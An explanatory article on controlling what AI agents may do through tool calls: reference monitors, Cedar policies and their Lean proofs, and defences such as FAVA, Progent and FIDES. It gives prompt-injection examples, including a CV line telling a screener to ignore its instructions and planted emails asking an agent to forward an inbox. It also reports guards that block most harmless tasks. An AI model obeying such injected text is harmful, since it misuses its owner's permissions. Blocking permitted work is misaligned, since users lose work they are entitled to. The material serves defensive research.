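# Verifying what AI agents are permitted to do, and undoing what they have done

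## Agents, authority and what a proof can cover

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. These actions can affect files, databases, email accounts, payment services and other programs. A chatbot can only draft a bad email, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox can send it. Operators therefore want assurance in advance that an agent will do only what they have permitted, and a way to undo a permitted action that turns out to be a mistake. Computer security researchers have worked on the first problem since the early 1970s, and several of their mathematical results apply directly to agents. The second problem is difficult because restoring a saved copy of an agent's files does not recall an email the agent has sent.

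### Tool calls and the text that steers them

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run operations such as sending an email or editing a file. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a call, a host program executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, where it can influence the next step. The model only produces text, which the host turns into an operation. The call's effect is the resulting change in the world, such as a message in someone's inbox or a row missing from a database. An effect is external if it falls on something the agent's own system does not control.

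The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets tool providers describe their tools to an agent's host program and lets the host invoke them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

A tool's output enters the same stream of text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. The news outlet The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A model that reads the CV may act on the line. This is called prompt injection, and it is easy to attempt through an email inbox because strangers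 can send messages there. Surapani and colleagues observe that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

Developers try to detect such attacks, to mark which parts of the input are data, and to train models to give real instructions priority. The NCSC regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. These measures may well make attacks rarer, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume that, for any call an agent can make, some text could lead it to make that call.

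### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

A permission is a rule that lets a named agent perform a named operation on a named resource under stated conditions. An agent's authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other agents and tools, given the permissions it holds. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. In a mailing-list thread, Nicol's *Permity* (2026), Alan Karp gave an everyday example. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, yet any visitor can see its contents because the server reads the file and displays it. Someone who checked only the permissions might wrongly conclude that secrets would be safe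 in that file.

Karp also noted that authority can change while permissions stay the same, because authority depends on how the invoked service behaves. If a provider updates a tool after an agent's owner has approved it, the same permission may have different consequences.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands for copying a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two names and has to run with the user's full access to the file system to open whatever files they refer to. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files first and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. Many agent tools resemble the first command. They take names as arguments, such as file paths, email addresses and account numbers, and use credentials that cover far more than the item named.

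Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example of what can go wrong with that arrangement. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

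The compiler was a deputy, a program that acts for someone else but has authority of its own. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff. It could not state which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize the holder to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have had to pass it a capability for that file, which the user would not have had.

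An agent that reads its owner's email holds the owner's permission to send mail, and a stranger can email it an instruction to use that permission. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, and the NCSC describes language models as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could rewrite Hardy's compiler so that it presented the right authority for each write, but nobody can rely on a language model to keep its sources apart in that way, and The Record reports that the traditional fixes do not apply to these models. People outside the model still decide which permissions the agent holds, however, and injected text cannot make the agent use a permission it does not have.

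### The reference monitor

Those decisions need a point of enforcement. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the standard design in a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report assumed that some user would be malicious and able to run arbitrary programs, which is close to the cautious assumption about an agent under prompt injection. Its answer was the reference monitor. For an agent, this is the component that checks every tool call before it runs and that the agent cannot bypass or alter. Anderson set three requirements:

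1. The monitor must always be invoked. If some programs run unchecked, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a monitor that the checked program can rewrite protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The commercial systems of the day did not meet these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because the system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. A monitor for an AI agent can fail the first requirement in a similar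 way. If the agent has a command line as well as MCP tools, a monitor that inspects only MCP calls misses any message the agent sends by running a script.

Anderson also made clear that the design assumes rather than ensures that the system has identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, that communications are secure, and that the hardware works.

### Why the proof is about the monitor

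A language model falls far short of the third requirement because it consists of billions of learned numbers and its input can be any text. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives a more general reason for not trying to verify the agent itself. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent $A$, whether any input will lead $A$ to generate a sequence of actions that violates a permission set $\Pi$. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input, which no algorithm can answer for all programs.

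Suppose a perfect verifier $V$ existed. For any Turing machine $M$ (the standard mathematical model of a program) and any input $w$, we could construct an agent $A_{M,w}$ whose system prompt tells it to ignore all outside instructions, simulate $M$ on $w$, and execute the forbidden action DELETE_ROOT if and only if $M$ halts. $V$ would label this agent "unsafe" if $M$ halts on $w$ and "safe" if it never does. $V$ would therefore solve the halting problem, so $V$ cannot exist.

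The theorem rules out only a single procedure that decides the question for every agent. Some agents are easy to judge; for example, Shi and colleagues remark that an agent that does nothing is always safe. The theorem also assumes that agents can perform any computation, an assumption based on research on agents with external memory and recursive tool use. A real agent has finite memory and a finite budget, so the question is decidable in principle, but the search would be far too large to run.

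The theorem does not rule out checking each call, because the monitor only has to decide whether a requested call is permitted, not predict whether $A_{M,w}$ will ever request DELETE_ROOT. It executes a request $c$ only if $c \in \Pi$, which is a simple lookup, so every call in the executed sequence $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ belongs to $\Pi$. This holds for every agent, whether or not $M$ halts and even if an attacker completely controls the agent, provided that the monitor meets Anderson's requirements.

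Shi and colleagues think that checks on individual steps still have the same problem. Their example is `ls -la`, which lists the files in a directory and looks harmless, followed later by `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything. Checking only the first command would not reveal the plan, and predicting the rest would require simulating the agent. This objection fails against a reference monitor, which can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, without having predicted it.

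Two points in their argument do hold. First, several calls, each permitted, may add up to something the owner would have forbidden. To catch this, the monitor has to remember earlier calls and the policy has to describe the bad combination. Second, no filter can tell in every case whether an input has turned the agent away from its user's intention. That is a question about the meaning of a computation, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm decides any non-trivial question of that kind for all programs. A monitor avoids this problem only while it decides on plain facts about the call. The problem returns with a call such as "run this script", whose argument is itself a program, so the monitor has to refuse the script or check its operations as they occur.

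### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what a monitor of this kind can achieve. The monitor in Schneider's analysis observes a program's steps one at a time and halts the program when the next step would violate the policy. It sees one execution and knows nothing of the future. From this Schneider derived three conditions that any enforceable policy must meet, where $p(\sigma)$ means that the execution $\sigma$ is acceptable:

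- The policy is a test on single executions. A program satisfies it exactly when $p(\sigma)$ holds for every execution $\sigma$ that the program can produce.
- No continuation repairs a violation. If $p(\tau)$ is false for a finite execution $\tau$, then $p(\tau\sigma)$ is false for every continuation $\sigma$.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If $p(\sigma)$ is false, then $p$ is already false for some finite prefix of $\sigma$.

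Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Ordinary access control is one, where the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. Another of Schneider's examples forbids any Send after a FileRead. A monitor can enforce this policy with two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves at the first read to "file read", where it rejects every Send. An agent's owner could use the same rule to stop outgoing messages once the agent has opened a confidential document.

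In that case, the owner really wants to keep the document's contents from leaking, which is not a safety property. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent had the secret been different, so a single execution is not enough to tell. Monitors handle leaks by enforcing something stricter, such as the ban on sending, so they also block harmless messages. Schneider also found that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program is halted. A monitor that can suppress or insert individual actions, instead of only halting the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

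A further complication is that permissions can change, as when one agent starts another and shares files with it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled this with an access matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands test for certain rights and then add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. Harrison and colleagues called a system safe, for a given starting matrix and a particular right, if no sequence of commands could enter that right into a cell that did not already contain it. Schneider uses the word "safe" differently.

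No algorithm answers their question in general. The proof simulates a Turing machine in the matrix. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. The symbol on a cell is a right that the subject holds over itself, and the machine's current state is another right, which the subject at the reading position holds over itself. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and adds others. The right that represents the final state can appear if and only if the machine reaches that state, and whether it does is undecidable. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found errors in two other arguments of the 1976 paper, but the undecidability result stands. They also proved it for more intuitive versions of the question, such as whether a right can ever appear in a matrix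 cell that lacked it at the start.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems and only obliges them to consider restricted or individual cases. Readers have nonetheless often taken it as proof that access control cannot be analyzed. Miller and Shapiro call it "depressingly easy" to design rules with undecidable consequences, but they cite three protection systems for which the question is decidable. The practical lesson is to choose tractable rules. One is attenuation, under which a delegated permission may be narrower than the one it came from but never wider. Such a permission is known to stay within its source without a search through possible future states.

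### Four things that "verified" can mean

Most formal verification relies on three kinds of software. A proof assistant checks every step of the mathematical proofs that people or other programs write in it. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula about things such as numbers and strings and tries to find values that make it true or to show that none exist. A model checker searches the states that a model of a system can reach for one that violates a stated property.

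People still have to choose which statement to prove, and "verified" can refer to at least four different statements about an agent. Suppose a company lets its agent send email to anyone in the company directory.

**The decision engine** is the software that evaluates the rule. A proof about the engine establishes that it returns "allow" exactly when the rule allows the call, but not that the rule is sensible. Cedar, Amazon's language for authorization policies, has such an engine.

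**The policy** is the full set of rules. A proof about the policy might establish that no combination of rules lets the agent write to an address outside the directory, even after a colleague adds an exception for the sales team.

**Whether the policy matches the company's intent** is a separate question. The company may have wanted to keep drafts among its employees, but the directory also lists outside contractors. Every proof about the engine and the policy can then succeed while the drafts leave the company. Schneider describes a technical version of the same gap. The rule against Send after FileRead captures the informal requirement only if Send covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Schneider advises deriving consequences from the formal policy, running it on scenarios and looking for surprises. This can expose a mismatch,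 but it cannot prove that none is left.

**The path from decision to effect** begins when the monitor authorizes an action. If the action is sending an email, the mail server may then forward it to an outside address, or an administrator may remove the recipient from the directory while the email waits in a queue. The effect is then one that the policy rejects, even though the decision was correct. Effect closure is the condition that no authorization already issued can still lead to such an effect.

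Each proof also has a trusted base, the components and assumptions it takes for granted, which usually include the compiler and the hardware. If any of these fail, the proof's conclusion can be false in practice. Anderson already asked for both a proof that the model of the system is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. Recent designs for agents do not always provide both. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues for four correctness properties from the structure of the design and acknowledges that these arguments are not formal proofs. Delegated permissions narrowed correctly in every trial of the policy engine, but the design has not yet been tested on a benchmark with a live agent.

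### Safety and useful completion

A monitor that refuses every call satisfies any safety property that monitors can enforce. Schneider notes that ruling out more executions never violates such a policy, even if no executions remain allowed. Schneider also describes a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can enforce a policy that forbids the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but a seller who stops acting also complies. "The customer eventually receives the service" is not a safety property, because delivery could still follow however long the customer has waited.

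Useful completion, meaning that the agent finishes the tasks the policy permits, therefore has to be a separate requirement. Part of it can be proved, namely that the monitor approves every call the policy allows. If the monitor still refuses too much, the fault is in the policy. The rest depends on the model and on outside services that no monitor controls, so operators have to measure it by giving the agent tasks to complete. Tallam proposes evaluating safety and utility together, so that a system cannot score well by blocking everything.

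## Deciding whether one tool call is allowed

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent asks to refund $450 on order 12345. Before the refund tool runs, a policy engine must allow or deny the request. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed the authorization language Cedar for such decisions and later used it to control agents' access to tools. Cedar is a useful example because its developers have published their proofs and a list of bugs that their tests missed.

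### From a request to an answer

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is the operation, the resource is the thing the operation applies to, and the context holds further facts, such as the tool's arguments. In an example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, a gateway (a server between the agent and its tools) assembles these parts for a refund. The agent's call arrives with a token from a login service, which identifies user-123 and gives the username "refund-agent". The gateway makes user-123 the principal and attaches the username as a tag. The tool's name becomes the action, the gateway itself is the resource, and the order number and amount go into the context. Slightly simplified, the relevant policy is:

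```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
       && context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The username matches and 450 is below 500, so the engine answers "allow".

A real policy set contains many such rules, some of which permit and some of which forbid. Let $P(r)$ be the set of permit policies that match a request $r$, and $F(r)$ the set of forbid policies that match it. Cedar's rule for combining them is

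$$\text{allow}(r) \iff P(r) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ F(r) = \emptyset.$$

Cedar therefore denies by default, because $P(r)$ is empty when nobody has written a matching permit. A single matching forbid also overrides any number of permits. The order in which the engine evaluates policies doesn't matter, because it doesn't change whether a set is empty. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes forbid policies as guardrails. If the shop forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, no permit that a colleague adds later will allow them.

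Errors are a weak point in this scheme. If a policy refers to an attribute that does not exist, perhaps because of a typo such as `resource.pwner` for `resource.owner`, Cedar ignores that policy and decides using the others. An ignored permit grants nothing, but if the ignored policy is a forbid, a call it should have blocked may go through. Cedar's validator guards against this by checking policies against a schema, which lists the application's entity types and their attributes, and rejecting any that could cause a type error. The protection holds as long as requests also conform to the schema.

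### What the Lean proofs cover

Cedar's developers wrote the engine twice, once as a short model in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and once as production code in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists seven properties that they proved about the model. Four concern the decision rule: a request that matches no permit is denied, a request that matches a forbid is denied, every allowed request matches some permit, and the order of the policies does not affect the decision. They also proved that the engine can skip policies irrelevant to a request without changing the answer, that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, and that every function finishes. The proofs cover all possible policies and requests, which testing could not do.

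The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. Most of the proof text concerns the validator, and that part took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. While working on the proofs, the developers found four bugs in the validator, one of which could make it run forever.

None of these proofs covers the 15,693 lines of Rust that customers run. Disselkoen and colleagues considered compiling the Lean version for production, but expected the generated code to be hard to debug, and judged that tools for verifying Rust directly were not yet adequate. They chose differential random testing instead, in which a program generates policies, data and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any difference in their results. Most purely random inputs would refer to things that do not exist and test only the error handling, so the main generator first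 generates a schema and then creates data, policies and requests that fit it. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most process millions of inputs.

Together with tests that check properties of the Rust code directly, this process found 21 bugs. Some were in the model, which rejected a valid form of internet address. The process missed other bugs, including an error in how the Rust code implemented the `in` operator, because the generators never produced an input that exposed it. Policies use `in` to check whether someone belongs to a group, so an error there could turn a denial into an approval. The developers fixed it, and AWS releases a new version only when its model, proofs and tests are up to date. Cedar's proofs therefore cover its design, while the running program is heavily tested but not proved correct.

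### Asking a solver what an edit changes

Cedar has no loops and its policies have no side effects, which makes it possible to translate them into formulas that an SMT solver can always decide. The shop can use this to check an edit before it takes effect. Suppose someone changes the refund limit from "below 500" to "at most 500" by replacing `<` with `<=`. With $u$ for the username and $a$ for the amount, the two versions are

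$$\text{Old}(u,a) = (u = \text{refund-agent}) \wedge (a < 500)$$

$$\text{New}(u,a) = (u = \text{refund-agent}) \wedge (a \le 500)$$

The shop asks the solver for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies, that is, values that make $\text{New} \wedge \neg\text{Old}$ true. $\text{New}$ fixes the username, so $\text{Old}$ can fail only if $a \ge 500$. Combined with $a \le 500$, this leaves only $a = 500$. The solver returns this counterexample, a request by refund-agent to refund exactly $500. The opposite query, $\text{Old} \wedge \neg\text{New}$, requires an amount both below and above 500. The solver reports that none exists, which proves that the edit removes no permissions.

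Tests with refunds of $450 and $550 would have given the same answers before and after the edit. The same slip appears in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which gives the requirement as "$500 or less" but enforces it with a policy that uses `< 500`. A solver can find that the two differ only at $500, but a person has to decide whether the shop wants to pay a refund of that amount.

Other edits are harder to judge by eye. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a bulk discount with an exception for limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 units. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. Cedar's analysis tool labels the new version "more permissive".

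### Proving the analysis correct

When the solver finds no difference between two policies, the shop relies on the translation from policies to formulas. A mistake in that translation could hide exactly the request that mattered. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, addresses this problem with a framework in Lean for building analyses and proving them correct. It has four verified components:

- The symbolic compiler translates policy expressions into formulas.
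- The symbolic authorizer adds Cedar's rule for combining permits and forbids.
- The hierarchy enforcer adds constraints on groups, for example that no group contains itself.
- The counterexample extractor turns the solver's answer back into a concrete request with its data.

Torlak derives the compiler's correctness from two simpler properties. Let $e$ be a policy expression, $\hat\varepsilon$ a request and its data with some values unknown, and $I$ an assignment of values to the unknowns. Interpretability means that filling in the values after compiling gives the same result as filling them in before:

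$$I(\text{compile}(e,\hat\varepsilon)) = \text{compile}(e, I(\hat\varepsilon)).$$

Reducibility means that when nothing is unknown, the compiler's output agrees with Cedar's own answer. In the refund rule, the compiler turns the condition on the amount into $a < 500$, which is true when $a = 450$. If the amount is known to be 450 from the start, the compiler immediately reduces $450 < 500$ to true, and Cedar also returns true. Given both properties, the proof of the full theorem takes four lines. An earlier attempt at a direct proof took about 8,000 lines to cover only part of the language, and Torlak found it fragile and hard to maintain.

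The extractor repairs the solver's answer, which assigns groups to infinitely many possible entities and may include impossible assignments. In one of Torlak's examples, a course category is its own ancestor. The extractor keeps the solver's answer for the entities that the policies can reach, gives all others no ancestors, and cuts the result down to a finite set of data. Torlak proved that this repair does not change how the policies behave. An analysis built on SymCert can therefore guarantee that if it reports no counterexample, none exists, and that any counterexample it reports is real. Both guarantees assume that the solver is correct and apply only to well-formed data.

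The framework took 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof. Torlak could then define five analyses in under an hour and prove them correct in seven hours. One checks whether a policy set allows everything that another allows, which is the question about the refund edit. A demonstration tool checked eight published example applications and found redundant or overshadowed policies in three, with median solving times below 40 milliseconds. For its production service, AWS rewrote the analyses in Rust and tests them daily against the Lean version, so here too the proofs apply to a model of the running code.

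### Enforcement at a gateway

AWS made its agent version of Cedar generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents, and its gateway passes their calls to tools. Once an administrator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It also removes any tool that the policies would always deny from the list shown to the model.

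AgentCore analyses the whole policy set when an administrator attaches it, and rejects the attachment if it finds a logical error. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be in both the Gold tier and the Platinum tier. The rule could never permit anything, because its author wrote "and" but meant "or".

Like any reference monitor, the gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, so Cedar's proofs don't cover what an agent does through a shell or its own network connection. The engine also has a LOG_ONLY mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. This mode is useful for trying out a policy, but while it is on, forbidden calls such as refunds still go through. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that in December 2026 AWS previewed further controls, including separate identities for agents, limits on model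 spending and new rule checks.

### From a person's words to a policy

All of this assumes that somebody has already written a policy. AgentCore lets administrators describe their rules in English, and a language model drafts the Cedar version. The validator then checks that the draft refers to real tools and parameters, and the analysis looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. AWS reports that this feedback significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures. These checks can find a policy that makes no sense, but they wouldn't flag `< 500` when the administrator asked for "$500 or less", because `< 500` is a valid condition.

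In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further and derive the permissions for each task from its description. They first looked at instruction files for coding agents in public software projects. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests, and in over 40% they contained nested conditions. A plain list of allowed tools cannot express such rules.

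FAVA first uses a language model to read the task and fill in a structured description of the intent, the assets involved, the actions, any obligations, and the "sinks" where data may end up. Each entry cites the text that supports it. Ordinary code then converts the description into a graph. Its nodes include files, tool calls and recipients, with labels such as "secret", and its edges show how data and control pass between them. Before each action that has an effect, an SMT solver checks whether the graph is consistent with the policy.

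Suppose an agent has read a file of passwords and now asks to send a summary of it over the network. The file's node carries the label "secret", which spreads along the edges to the summary and on to the sending step $v$. Let $H[v,\text{secret}]$ mean that the label has reached $v$, and $A[v,\text{net:send}]$ that $v$ has permission to send. The policy requires

$$\neg(H[v,\text{secret}] \wedge A[v,\text{net:send}]).$$

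The label makes the first term true, and the requested action requires the second to be true. These constraints contradict each other, so FAVA blocks the call and reports the path from the file to the network. The label remains even if the file is summarized, because only a tool that the policy designates as trusted to redact secrets can remove it.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the evidence is in the graph. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given finite graph and a fixed policy, any permissions the solver grants obey the rules about forbidden flows. They do not claim that the language model has extracted everything relevant from the task. They also assume that every effect passes through FAVA's gateway, that the software behind it does nothing beyond the permissions granted, and that the policy and the list of trusted redaction tools are correct.

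They tested FAVA on 801 cases, each of which the system should block or allow. OctoBench contains coding tasks governed by a project's instructions, OpenAgentSafety contains workplace tasks with safety risks, and the two ActPlane sets test file and data flows. The table also shows the score of a system that blocks everything, calculated from the same counts.

| Cases | Should be blocked | Of these, FAVA blocked | Should be allowed | Of these, FAVA allowed | FAVA's accuracy | Blocking everything |
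|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 201 | 196 | 16 | 1 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 303 | 301 | 56 | 2 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 | 114 | 76 | 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 638 | 631 | 163 | 94 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

FAVA's overall accuracy was 90.5%, but its results differed sharply between test sets. On the two sets where it had to work from natural-language tasks, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases and did no better than blocking everything. One reason is that the gateway also blocks a call when the language model labels the task sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous, even if the solver has found no forbidden flow. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because they preferred safety to usefulness.

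The perfect scores on ActPlane also need careful interpretation. In the 190 trace cases, the benchmark supplied the evidence about what had happened, so these cases test the later stages much more than the extraction. On the 35 public cases, replacing the solver with a rule that considers each step alone cut accuracy from 100% to 42.9%, the same as having no guard. Following data across steps evidently matters there, although GuardAgent, a defence that prompts a language model, also scored 100% on those cases.

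Most of the errors come from the extraction. In one case the agent was formatting an apology that quoted the user's own offensive words, and FAVA blocked it as new abuse. In another, the model missed a project's rules about tests and exports, so the solver never received them and allowed the action. Speed is less of a concern, since preparing a task took 18.9 seconds on average and the median check took under a millisecond.

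*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver for a narrower job, checking whether a policy change would expand an agent's permissions. A Progent policy lists allowed and forbidden calls for each tool, with conditions on the arguments. A language model writes the first version from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. For example, an agent that is summarizing emails for a colleague on Slack may read an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule that permits the forwarding, the solver identifies the rule as an expansion, so it needs approval.

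On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the number of tasks completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both experiments the system approved every expansion automatically, so the results show that the language model usually wrote narrow policies and do not depend on the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies and expansions instead, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

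Progent's guarantee depends on the first policy. If the model grants too many permissions at the start, later checks will preserve them, and an attack that uses only permitted calls will succeed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that the guarantees depend heavily on policies being correct and complete. Unlike FAVA's solver, Progent's also does not track data from one call to the next.

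### Correct decisions on wrong data

An engine can apply the right policy without error and still allow the wrong call, because it does not check whether the facts in the request are true. In AgentCore, the username comes from the login token, which the language model cannot alter, but the refund amount comes from the model's own tool call. Relying on the model for the amount does little harm, because the tool pays whatever amount is in the call, and a policy that limits this amount therefore limits the payment.

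AWS gives an example of a policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order and reads the order date from the tool's arguments. The date describes something that has already happened, and the model may get it wrong or copy a false one from an injected instruction. If the false date is recent enough, the engine would apply the 90-day rule correctly and still not block a late refund. The shop can prevent this by having the gateway or the refund tool look up the date in the shop's records. More generally, a policy needs to account for where a piece of data came from as well as its value.

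Identity data can be wrong too. If an employee has moved to another department but the login service still lists the old role, the engine will apply the old role's permissions. Some policies also depend on a statistical judgment. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* demonstrates a rule that forbids a request when a content filter detects violence. Cedar enforces the filter's result even when it is wrong.

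The software around the engine can introduce its own errors. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a flaw in Cedar's Java library, which the developers have since fixed. If a caller controlled the field names in data that a service used to build part of a request, the caller could make the engine treat an ordinary record as a reference to an entity, such as a user or a group. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) concerns a component that connects Cedar to web applications and could behave incorrectly when overlapping web addresses required different permissions. Cedar's theorems about forbids and default denial remained true despite these flaws, because the theorems don't cover how other software prepares a request.

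## Permissions that depend on earlier calls

The online shop's policy allows any refund below $500, so an agent that refunds $450 on the same order ten times passes the check every time. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) uses "stateless" for policies like this, which an engine can evaluate from the request alone. A limit on the total refunded is stateful, because the engine also needs the amount already refunded. A similar problem arises when permission depends on where an argument came from. An email address looks the same whether the user typed it or an attacker planted it in a web page, so a check on the address alone cannot distinguish the two. A monitor can handle both cases if it keeps a record of earlier calls.

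### Labels that follow data

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s for tracking where data came from and who may see it. Each piece of data carries a label, and software computes a label for everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent system called FIDES on this idea. Its integrity labels mark data as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and its confidentiality labels list the people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$:

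$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad \{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}.$$

A text that mixes trusted and untrusted sources is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the mixture.

FIDES checks the labels before each call. One typical policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient may read its contents. Once the model has read an email from outside, nobody can tell which parts of its input shaped its next request, so FIDES labels the request untrusted. The first policy then blocks a payment that an attacker asked for, but it also blocks every legitimate payment after the model has read any such email.

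FIDES avoids some of this overblocking by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the variable's contents, then passes the resulting variable to the messaging tool. The planner never reads the emails, so its decision to send a message remains trusted. An attacker can still corrupt the summary but cannot change who receives it. If the plan depends on the emails' contents, such as whether one requests a meeting, the planner can get a yes-or-no answer from the second model. A policy may treat that answer as safe enough because it gives an attacker control over only one bit.

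CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also separates the two models. Its planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value and checks them against a policy at each tool call.

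Neither system stops every leak. Costa and colleagues proved that FIDES can prevent secrets from flowing directly into public places, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a subtler gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a public variable `rich` to true, changes it to false if the user's secret bank balance is low, and then sends an email if `rich` is still true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the email reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues designed a small language for writing agents and proved in Lean that secrets cannot influence public results in this way, although they may still affect whether a program finishes.

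### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, whose tasks simulate office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
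| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The checks stopped all 152 attacks that had succeeded against the ordinary agent, but the agent completed only half as many tasks. Hiding text in variables recovered only part of that loss. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the variables. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

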